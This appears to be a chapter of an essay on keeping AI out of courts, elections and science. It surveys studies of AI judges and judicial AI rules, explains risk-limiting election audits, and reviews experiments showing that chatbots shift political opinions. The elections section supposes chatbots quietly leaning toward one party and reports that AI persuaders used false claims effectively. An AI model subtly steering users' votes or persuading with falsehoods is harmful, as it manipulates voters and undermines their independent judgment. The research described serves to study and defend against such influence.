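Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case was a simulated war crimes appeal with four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as had been true of students. The opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

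Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version of the case, so the result for judges is less certain than the result for the model. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a much larger study with similar results, compared three models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the legal rule against what seemed fair. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them a little less rigid. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

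In a later experiment, Posner and collaborators tested how human judges and AI models chose which jurisdiction's law to apply to a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. This favours AI for disputes with a clear rule and ordinary stakes. But some legal tests, such as whether someone acted reasonably, are deliberately vague, and when judges disagree about them, it can be hard to tell whether one of them made a mistake or they simply exercised their judgment differently.

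The case for keeping AI out of courts depends more on the rigidity of AI judges than on their accuracy. If lawmakers gradually stopped serving the public, AI judges that followed the law strictly would apply every harmful rule in full, whereas some human judges would resist. But human discretion is an unreliable protection, because a judge who is lenient to a likeable defendant may be harsh to an unlikeable one, even when the law requires neither, as in the war crimes experiment.

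The models in these experiments are one or two years old, and developers might also train future models to be more flexible. But the developers would then be choosing how lenient every courtroom using those models should be.

Posner doubts that AI will replace judges soon, partly because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. But Posner also believes that judges' published reasons often differ from their real ones, so models and judges differ less in this respect than it seems. When a case could go either way, Posner still wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

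### Where courts exclude AI now

The best figures come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 502 federal judges, chosen at random from 1,738, in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60 percent had used AI in their work, but only 22.4 percent used it weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent. Only 1.8 percent used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, according to the legal technology site LawNext. The same share, about two judges, reported using it to "make decisions".

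Jaitley and colleagues also asked judges about their AI rules for people who work in their chambers (the judge's own office). Of 108 judges who answered, 20.4 percent formally prohibited AI, a third permitted it, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. One judge who reported a ban still let clerks use AI for research in Westlaw, a legal database. The number of bans also doesn't show how many chambers worked without AI, because some judges had never used it. Across the whole survey, 38.4 percent of judges had never used any of the listed AI tools in their work, and 45 percent said that others in their chambers did not use AI, according to LawNext. The overall results have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and judges with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. AI use has probably grown in the year since the survey.

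Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, imposed one of the best-known court bans on AI after he issued a faulty opinion in June 2025. He blamed an intern's use of generative AI and barred staff from using AI for research or drafting. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who uses AI for some first drafts, thinks judges should "run towards technology." A ban cannot undo the training of new interns, who, Goddard warns, may have learned to write with AI at law school and assume that it is acceptable in chambers.

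On August 31, 2026, the chief judges of Quebec's courts signed guidelines on judges' use of generative AI, the *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines advise judges not to use it for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome or writing the reasons. Judges may consider using it for minor tasks, such as finding a passage in one specified document or putting facts they have already identified in chronological order. They may also use it to correct their own writing, except for draft judgments.

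Under these guidelines, AI may report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what was relevant or credible. This division will be hard to maintain, because a one-page summary of two days of testimony must leave most of it out, and an AI that chooses what to omit is judging what is relevant. An optional checklist offers better protection. Judges can use it to check whether they formed their own view before consulting the AI and kept a record of that view.

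In a statement published by the Cour supérieure du Québec (2026), Quebec's chief judges declared that generative AI could not do the work of judging "même en partie" (even in part). But Quebec's judicial AI guidelines are recommendations, cover only generative AI, and include no penalties. They came a few months after La Presse reported that a Quebec decision had cited nonexistent cases, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects that the guidelines don't explain how to use AI properly. This is only partly fair, because the guidelines list permitted uses, though the courts have not yet approved a tool for them.

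On November 30, 2026, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI while presenting an argument or during trial (Hürriyet Daily News, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*, 2026). At a hearing that month, a lawyer had answered nearly all of her questions by reading a chatbot's replies from a phone. The order keeps some AI-written material from reaching the judge, as level 3 requires. But its reported wording does not cover the court's own staff, who could still draft every ruling with AI.

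The US courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that lets judges use and experiment with AI but holds them accountable for the results. In August 2025, the judiciary published a draft evidence rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the wider effort to write rules has since stalled over the burden on lawyers, the speed of technical change and the difficulty of defining AI, and that officials are close to shelving it.

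The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if courts are meant to use it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Developers must test and document high-risk systems and make it possible for people to oversee them. Administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, generally fall outside this category. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. The Act therefore relies on the kind of oversight that Green found people are often unable to provide.

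| Rule | What it excludes | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Bans by about a fifth of surveyed US judges | AI use by staff, sometimes with exceptions | 2 at most |
| Judge Neals's ban | AI in staff research and drafting | 2 for those tasks |
| Quebec's guidelines | Generative AI in reasoning, weighing evidence and deciding | 2 for judging, 1 for minor tasks (advisory) |
| Judge Rosenstengel's order | AI use by lawyers and litigants during argument and trial | Part of 3, without 2 |
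| US interim guidance | No general exclusion, but judges answer for their work | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Final decisions by AI | 1 |

### One case from filing to judgment

A judgment depends on the work of many people besides the judge, and AI can influence it through any of them. In a hypothetical case, software at a benefits agency has stopped the disability payments of a warehouse worker with a back injury. She sues the agency in a level 2 court, whose judges and staff use no AI.

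1. Filing. The worker describes her injury to a chatbot, which writes her claim. It may leave out the detail that would have won the case, or add one that isn't true. In a less strict court, software might also decide how urgent the claim was and which judge would hear it, before any person had read it. This court has a clerk interview her and assigns the judge by lot.

2. Evidence. Her doctor's notes come from a program that listens to appointments and writes them up, and another program read the scan of her spine. The agency submits a score for her fitness to work and a video of a woman lifting boxes. The judge can question the doctor, have a radiologist read the original scan, and require whoever filmed the video to testify. Nobody can cross-examine the score, so the judge can insist that an official defend the agency's decision without it.

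3. Briefs. Lawyers on both sides write their arguments with AI. The visible danger is invented cases. The Canadian law firm Lavery describes a 191-page brief to Quebec's building regulator with numerous references that did not exist, and an Oklahoma case in which lawyers had to pay $6,000 in penalties and more than $23,000 in fees. A clerk can find false references by looking them up. It is harder to notice a real precedent that nobody mentioned. If both lawyers used the same model, it might have overlooked the same argument for each of them, and the judge would never hear it.

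4. Legal databases. The judge looks for earlier rulings on what counts as "light work". AI may rank the search results and write the summaries above them, and some of the rulings may contain AI-written passages. The judge might also be tempted to ask a chatbot what the phrase ordinarily means. A US appeals judge did something similar to find out whether installing a trampoline in the ground was "landscaping". Daniel Ho of Stanford objects in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that a chatbot is not a way of looking up American English, because that ignores how companies train and tune it. This court uses dictionaries and an index that people compiled.

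5. The hearing and its transcript. Speech-recognition software could turn "I can't lift it" into "I can lift it". The judge who heard the worker would notice, but an appeal court that read only the transcript might not. The court therefore employs a stenographer and keeps the recording. It also needs an order like Rosenstengel's, since a lawyer with a phone can bring a chatbot into the room.

6. Clerks. A clerk researches the law and writes the judge a memo. One judge in the federal survey had a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked AI for its own version. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's memo were fake. A clerk who secretly used a better tool at home would be much harder to catch. The judge can ask the clerk to explain the memo aloud and to say which arguments it rejected.

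7. The judgment. The judge writes the decision by hand. Other judges have been more relaxed. Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the paragraph in a judgment, having already known what it should say. Once this court publishes its ruling, a database may attach an AI summary, which other judges may read instead. The agency's software also has to restart the payments.

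Level 2 removes AI from the court's sorting, transcripts, memos and drafts. The claim, medical notes, video and briefs come from outside the court and may still involve AI. Banning AI in all of those would hurt the worker most if she could not afford a lawyer, because the agency could. The court could instead apply level 3 only to the facts that decide the case. Here the main question is how much she can lift, which the judge can settle by hearing from her and a doctor who has examined her in person.

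### Comparing cases decided with and without AI

Most courts would probably find it too expensive to exclude AI from every case. A court that let its judges use AI could still decide a random share of cases without it and compare the results. Suppose 50 judges decide 20,000 disability appeals a year, normally with AI's help, and grant 30 percent of them. A lottery at filing selects some appeals for the judges to decide without AI. Because the selection is random, both groups should contain a similar mix of strong and weak claims. If the judges grant 35 percent of the appeals they decide without AI, either AI has affected the decisions or the difference is due to chance.

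The court needs enough cases to tell these apart. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance, called power, of detecting a difference of the size that matters to them. The number of cases needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With grant rates of 0.30 and 0.35, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 cases in each group. If the court instead compares the AI-free cases with all the others, about 740 AI-free cases are enough. Detecting a smaller change, from 30 to 31 percent, would take about 33,000 cases in each group, more than the court hears in a year.

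These figures hold only if it doesn't matter which judge hears a case. Suppose the court gave all 740 AI-free appeals to two judges, and that judges' grant rates typically differ from the average by eight percentage points. The two judges' average would then typically be off by about 5.7 points (8 ÷ √2), which is more than the difference the court is looking for. If both judges were lenient, the court could wrongly conclude that AI lowers the grant rate.

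A better design would have all 50 judges decide about 15 appeals each without AI. The court could then compare each judge's decisions with and without it, which would largely remove the effect of some judges being more lenient than others. But judges who use AI for the rest of the year may have picked up habits from it, and the comparison would then understate its effect. A separate group of judges who never used AI would avoid this problem, but it would need to be fairly large.

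The court could also have two judges decide the same appeal separately, one with AI and one without. If they disagreed on 15 percent of appeals, and the judges without AI granted a share of appeals five percentage points higher, about 470 appeals would be enough to detect the difference. The court could then read the appeals on which the judges disagreed. But it would have to hear the witnesses twice or have both judges attend one hearing, and it would need a rule for which decision counted.

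Comparing grant rates can reveal an average shift that no single case would show. It can also reveal whether the shift grows each year, which is especially useful for detecting a gradual loss of influence. The court should account for repeated testing, because if AI had no effect and the court tested every year at the 5 percent level, it would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

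AI could change which appeals judges grant without changing how many they grant, so equal grant rates would not prove that it had no effect. Suppose judges would grant 30 of the same 100 appeals with AI and 30 without it, but only 15 appeals would be granted both ways. Using AI would then change the result for 30 claimants. Detecting this would require deciding the same appeals both with and without AI, rather than comparing two separate groups.

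If judges working without AI reached different decisions from judges using it, the difference would not show who was right. Judges working without AI might be more sensitive to real hardship, or they might be easier to fool. The court could ask a panel to review disputed cases without telling its members which decisions involved AI. It could also check later outcomes, such as whether people who lost their appeals found work.

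The comparison would also miss any influence that reached both groups. If AI wrote the law, the medical notes and the briefs, the two grant rates could shift together for years without differing. Comparison with an AI-free group at level 2 measures only the effect of AI inside the court. To also measure the effect of AI in the evidence, the court would need a level 3 group, with in-person testimony and records that people wrote.

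The parties could also bias the comparison. If the agency learned which appeals would go to a judge without AI, it might settle the ones it expected to lose, and the appeals left in the two groups would no longer be comparable. The court should therefore reveal the lottery's result as late as it can and count every appeal in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if it settles.

Before the first results arrive, the court should decide how large a difference would make it stop using AI, and whether it would be able to stop. If AI lets each judge decide twice as many appeals, suspending it would leave 10,000 appeals a year undecided, and the judges would be under great pressure to explain the difference away.

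## Elections

Voting and counting are easier to keep free of AI than a court is, because people can do both with pens, boxes and tables, as whole countries still do. It is harder to keep AI from influencing how people vote, since they make up their minds over months, at home, from news, advertising and conversations that AI may have produced.

For each stage of an election, the table gives the strictest level of exclusion that seems realistic.

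| Stage | Strictest realistic level | How AI could still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Voter rolls | 1 | Software picks the names that officials consider removing |
| Campaign | None | AI produces advertisements, news and political conversation |
| Casting | 2 | Some disabled voters need a machine to mark their ballots |
| Counting | 2, if people count by hand | Scanner software could miscount |
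| Audit | 3 | Records of where the ballots are stored may come from software |
| Disputes | 2, or 3 for the ballots themselves | Lawyers and witnesses may rely on AI |

Voter rolls are large databases, so officials will keep using software to find people who have died or moved away. Suppose a program checks 4 million names and wrongly marks one in a thousand for removal. Those 4,000 voters could decide a close race, and counting the ballots would not show that they were missing. Officials can write to each marked voter before removing anyone. Polling stations can also let people missing from the list cast provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they have checked whether each person may vote.

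Voters can mark a paper ballot without using any software. Electronic voting machines are riskier. Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, stated in a notarised declaration (2020) that someone could install fraudulent software on any computer that records or counts votes. If a machine prints the ballot and the voter doesn't read it, the paper may record a choice the voter didn't make.

### Software that nobody has to trust

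Machines can count votes safely even if their software is faulty or malicious, as long as a wrong result leaves evidence that people can find. Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed this standard in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, which defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A stricter version also requires that officials can correct the result without holding the election again.

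A touchscreen machine with no paper record fails this test. If it stores a vote for B when the voter chose A, nothing remains to show the mistake. Rivest (2008) notes that paper ballots read by an optical scanner pass, because people can compare the scanner's total with the paper. But somebody has to make the comparison, and checking every ballot would take as long as counting them all by hand.

A risk-limiting audit reduces the work of hand counting. Officials check a random sample of the paper ballots and keep enlarging it until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. If the limit is 5 percent and the machines named the wrong winner, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count.

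In the simplest kind, a ballot-polling audit, people look at individual ballots and never consult the machine's record of them. A common method is called BRAVO, and *RAIRE* (2019) sets out its steps. In a two-candidate race where the machines reported 55 percent for A and 45 percent for B, it would work like this:

1. Officials store the ballots securely and list how many are in each box. People should make this list themselves, because faulty software could leave out a box.
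2. After announcing the machine count, officials roll dice in public to choose which ballots to examine. Nobody can know in advance which ones these will be.
3. Officials take out the first chosen ballot and show it to observers from both parties.
4. They keep a score that starts at 1. A ballot for A multiplies it by 1.1, which is A's reported share divided by one half. A ballot for B multiplies it by 0.9, B's reported share divided by one half.
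5. When the score passes 20, which is 1 divided by the 5 percent risk limit, they stop and confirm that A won. Until then, they draw another ballot.
6. If the score stays low for too long, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine count.

The score behaves like a gambler's money. If the machines were wrong and the race was really a tie, each ballot would be equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth, which is a fair bet. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If B had actually won, the bets would be worse than fair. If B had won 52 to 48, for example, the audit would wrongly confirm A about 0.5 percent of the time.

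If A really did win by 55 to 45, the score tends to grow. A typical sample of 600 ballots would contain 330 for A and 270 for B, giving a score of 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20. Rivest (2015), in *DiffSum*, gives a general estimate of the average sample, 2 ln(1/α) ÷ m², where α is the risk limit and m is the winner's margin as a fraction of the votes. With a 5 percent risk limit, this becomes roughly 6 ÷ m²:

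| Result | Margin | Average number of ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 20 points | 150 |
| 55–45 | 10 points | 600 |
| 52.5–47.5 | 5 points | 2,400 |
| 50.5–49.5 | 1 point | 60,000 |

Cutting the margin to a tenth of its size makes the required sample a hundred times larger. The number of voters hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the total, so a 55–45 result needs about 600 ballots in a city or in a country of 50 million voters. In a town with 20,000 voters, a 50.5–49.5 result would mean a full hand count. These sample sizes are averages, and an unlucky draw requires more ballots. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests starting with two to four times the average for a roughly 90 percent chance of finishing without drawing more.

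BRAVO uses the machine count only to decide how much to bet on each ballot. If the software reports a large but false win for A, the audit bets heavily on A and loses as auditors draw ballots for B. The software can slow the audit, but it cannot raise the chance of confirming a wrong winner above 5 percent. This holds even if the software is far more capable than the auditors, because they read paper ballots that it cannot alter. They don't have to understand the scanner, inspect its code or rely on another AI to check it.

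An election has a definite answer that can be checked against the machine count, because anyone can look at the marks on the ballots. If the machines fail that check, people can count all the same ballots themselves. The court that compared decisions made with and without AI could find that they differed without knowing which were right.

The audit shows only that the declared winner matches the paper ballots. It cannot reveal that someone replaced a box of ballots, that a machine printed false ones, or that eligible voters were turned away. Physical security has to guard against those dangers through seals, signed records and observers from rival parties who stay with the boxes.

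### Whether ordinary citizens can check the result

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on electronic machines in 39 voting districts, according to the Library of Congress (2009). Two citizens challenged the use of these machines, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled it unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that elections must be public, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and "without special expert knowledge". They let the election result stand because nobody had shown that the machines had miscounted.

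The court did not ban voting machines, but its standard is stricter than software independence in one way. Rivest and Wack require only that someone be able to detect a wrong result. Some voting systems meet that requirement with cryptography. Mathematicians could check such a system thoroughly, but most voters would have to trust them. Voters who could not follow the proof might ask an AI to check it, and they would be trusting software again.

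Anyone can watch officials roll dice and read ballots in a risk-limiting audit, but understanding why 600 ballots are enough for a whole country takes some statistics. Simpler stopping rules, such as Rivest's DiffSum, help. Officials start with 24 ballots and decide whether to stop based on the two candidates' tallies and the number of digits in the total number of ballots. A person could do this on paper, though many voters would still find a full count more convincing.

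### What full hand counts cost

Germany counts its federal elections by hand on election night, with the help of more than 600,000 volunteers. The job is manageable because each voter makes only two choices. An American ballot may have dozens of contests, from president to county judge, and counters have to go through it again for each one.

In 2023, election staff in Mohave County, Arizona, tried counting 850 ballots by hand. Seven people took three days and made 46 errors. The staff estimated that hand counting a full election would cost the county more than $1.1 million, and its governing board decided against it. The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere and three colleagues studied recounts in Wisconsin after elections in 2011 and 2016. They found that first counts done by scanner had been more accurate, on average, than those done by hand.

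Tired people counting ballots by hand lose their place or put a ballot on the wrong pile. But these errors usually favour neither side, and two teams counting the same pile separately can catch most of them. Faulty software could make the same error in every county and help the same candidate each time. A slightly less accurate hand count may therefore protect better against fraud, and an audit gives most of that protection at much lower cost.

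Joe Biden's lead in Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so small, at less than 0.3 percentage points, that a ballot-polling audit would have needed more than 650,000 ballots on average. Officials instead counted all five million by hand within about a week. The hand count confirmed the winner, and its total differed from the machine count by about 0.1 percent. Officials also found several thousand ballots that local officials had left out of the original count.

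About 98 percent of votes in the 2024 US election had a paper record, with Louisiana the main exception. Far fewer were covered by a risk-limiting audit. Colorado held the first statewide one in 2017, and only a minority of states require them. Many other states check a fixed share of precincts or machines, which is more than they need after a landslide and may be too little after a close race. Most of the country therefore has the paper records that software independence requires but does not always audit them well.

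### How much AI can change voters' minds

An election audit would not detect AI persuasion, because it only checks that the count matches the ballots voters marked. If AI persuaded a tenth of the electorate to change sides, all the ballots would still be genuine and the counts would still agree.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much AI models can shift political opinions in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved ratings by 11.8 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to an earlier conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent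 of that conversation's effect remained after a month.

In these experiments, giving models information about each person added only about 0.4 points to their persuasive effect, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter's personality. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Factual claims made more difference. Models told to provide information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

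Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising achieves on average, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*. The effect was about three times as large in Canada and Poland in 2025, and it fell by 78 percent in Poland when the AI could not cite facts, as Science in Poland reports. In all three countries, AI models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so voters in a real campaign might react differently.

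By 2026, AI could persuade people in text conversations better than highly skilled humans could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with online workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Letting the debaters practise against the AI did not significantly improve their results.

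The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which of their partners had made things up.

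In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. A single conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on a vote in November, but someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every week would keep renewing its influence.

AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering their names and email addresses on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the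 petition. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its supporters to vote than to convert its opponents, though signing a petition takes less effort than voting.

All these researchers paid people to take part. A campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot without paying them, and that may be the harder task. If a million people voted and the result would otherwise be 50.5% to 49.5%, switching just over 5,000 votes would change the winner. If one conversation in 50 switched a vote, the campaign would need about 250,000 conversations, or one with every fourth voter.

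Companies that run popular chatbots already have conversations with many voters. If one of them let its chatbot lean slightly towards one party, each user would see only an ordinary answer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that companies could gain political power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A slight lean might also arise by accident in training. In either case, people would still vote freely and in secret, but their votes would reflect less independent judgment, at a time when governments might already depend less on their voters.

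### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns took up AI advertising quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 elections. For the 2026 midterms, it had found about $20 million by May and just under $80 million by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By October 11, the total was more than $137 million, spent on 220 ads. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a post-election count of $187 million.

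Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81 percent of the ads in the October count and Democratic ones paid for 12 percent, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). In the post-election count, Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90 percent.

Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, while others made up statements by opponents. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-made version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads could still influence voters who recognised them as AI, and could lead others to stop believing anything.

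The totals measure how much campaigns spent, and nobody has shown how many votes the ads changed. The totals are also too low, because the researchers could find an AI ad only if it carried a label, a journalist reported it, or their staff noticed something artificial. They count only advertising, so they leave out chatbot conversations, which the experiments suggest are more persuasive than a fixed message.

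### Labels, quiet periods and citizens' assemblies

More than 30 American states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, by the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a label, but only 27 percent of the ads in the October count had one. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for labels.

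A label can also be too small to help. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, told KEYT that he did not at first notice the small-print label in the corner of a deepfake of Talarico. Penalties may come too late. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon was still investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a congressional candidate who had already lost his primary, had broken its labelling law.

Better labels might not do much either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that earlier research has not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Telling people whose side the AI is on may help more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Requiring every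 campaign chatbot to name its sponsor could use this effect. But distrust would also make people less likely to correct their mistakes, since ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe.

Many countries have a quiet period of a day or two before a vote, when campaigning stops. Texas bans political deepfakes for the last 30 days before an election, which gives candidates some protection from a fake they would have no time to answer, but the ban doesn't cover earlier fakes. In June, months before the vote, AI ads from one group had already received roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to PolitiFact.

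A quiet period for chatbots would have to be long to let persuasion wear off, because more than a third of the effect in the 2025 British experiments remained after a month. Banning political conversation with AI for half a year would also stop people from asking when the polls open or what a candidate proposes. A narrower rule could stop companies' chatbots from arguing for a candidate in the last few weeks before the vote, but it would be hard to enforce against people who run their own models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to move people by about 9 points, up from 6, by having a second program pick its most persuasive replies.

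In-person citizens' assemblies come closest to an AI-free zone for forming opinions. Organisers choose members of the public by lot to question experts and discuss an issue over several weekends. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and the following year 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Organisers could keep phones out of the room, give members printed material written by people, and have witnesses testify in person. The meetings would then be level 3, but members would go home each evening to their usual sources of information.

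An assembly could not easily measure how far AI had changed public opinion, since its members might disagree with the public only because they had spent weeks studying the question. A fairer comparison would use two assemblies chosen by the same lottery, one with AI and one without. Two groups of 100 people would reliably reveal only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, by the formula for comparing court decisions, and the comparison would be even less precise if members influence one another. An assembly can do more by publishing its reasons so that voters can compare them with what a chatbot has told them, although many will probably ask the chatbot for a summary.

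## Science

The experts who advise citizens' assemblies and testify in court get most of their knowledge from scientific research. If AI distorted that research, a sincere human witness could mislead an AI-free court. A society would also need research to find out whether AI was harming it, because slow changes in health, income or opinion are hard to see without measurements.

Nobody could keep all of science free of AI, so anyone designing this hedge has to choose which parts to protect. Suppose a popular medical chatbot gradually starts recommending a drug that works slightly worse than the old one. To discover this, somebody has to record which patients recover, other researchers have to repeat the study, reviewers have to judge whether the work is sound, and somebody has to test the chatbot. If AI does all of these jobs, the same error about the drug could spoil them all. Inventing better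 drugs isn't necessary for catching the error, so that work has less need of protection.

Discovery therefore seems to need less protection than measurement, replication, peer review and the evaluation of AI systems. The main argument against this ranking is that AI could affect which questions researchers ask, and a harm that nobody studies could go unnoticed.

### How AI could narrow research

The anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett gave an influential version of this warning in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They identified four roles that scientists imagine for AI, which Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI and unintended consequences* lists as oracle, surrogate, quant and arbiter. An oracle reads the literature and suggests ideas, a surrogate replaces human subjects in experiments, a quant analyses data too complex for people,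 and an arbiter judges papers.

Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists who rely too much on AI may think they understand more than they do. This would make it harder to notice a monoculture forming, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the others. Science would then enter a phase where "we produce more but understand less," and become less innovative and more vulnerable to errors.

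They offered an argument but did not measure how far research had narrowed. Hao, Xu and colleagues measured this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers that used AI methods, or 0.75 percent of the total. Human experts checked a sample of the model's classifications.

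To compare how wide a range of topics the papers covered, the researchers used another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured each batch's "knowledge extent", the distance from the batch's average position to its farthest paper.

The median knowledge extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper engaged with one another 22 percent less than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without engaging much with each other's work.

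Individual scientists had good reasons to use AI. Those who did published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. A scientist who avoided AI would be at a disadvantage, much like a manager who kept employing people out of loyalty.

But the 4.63 percent difference does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers were under 1 percent of the total, and adding them narrows science only if researchers give up other topics to do AI work. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data predate chatbots, and their method misses papers whose abstracts don't mention AI.

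Other evidence is more favourable to AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use in research to greater novelty and more citations, though the benefit depends on how researchers use it. Both findings could be right, because each paper in a crowded area may contain something new while researchers neglect other areas.

Hao and colleagues found that AI work concentrated on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. This is the most important finding for an AI-free zone because gradual disempowerment has poor data. Nobody keeps a long record of how much influence ordinary people have over decisions. Researchers who chose topics with plentiful data would probably neglect disempowerment, even if no AI system discouraged them from studying it.

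### AI in papers and peer reviews

AI now helps to write most papers in at least some fields. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found signs of AI assistance in around 10 percent of all papers published in 2024. Based on words that language models tend to overuse, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that the share in astronomy was about 54 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in the first half of 2026. It also cites a figure of 89 percent for biomedical papers in late 2025.

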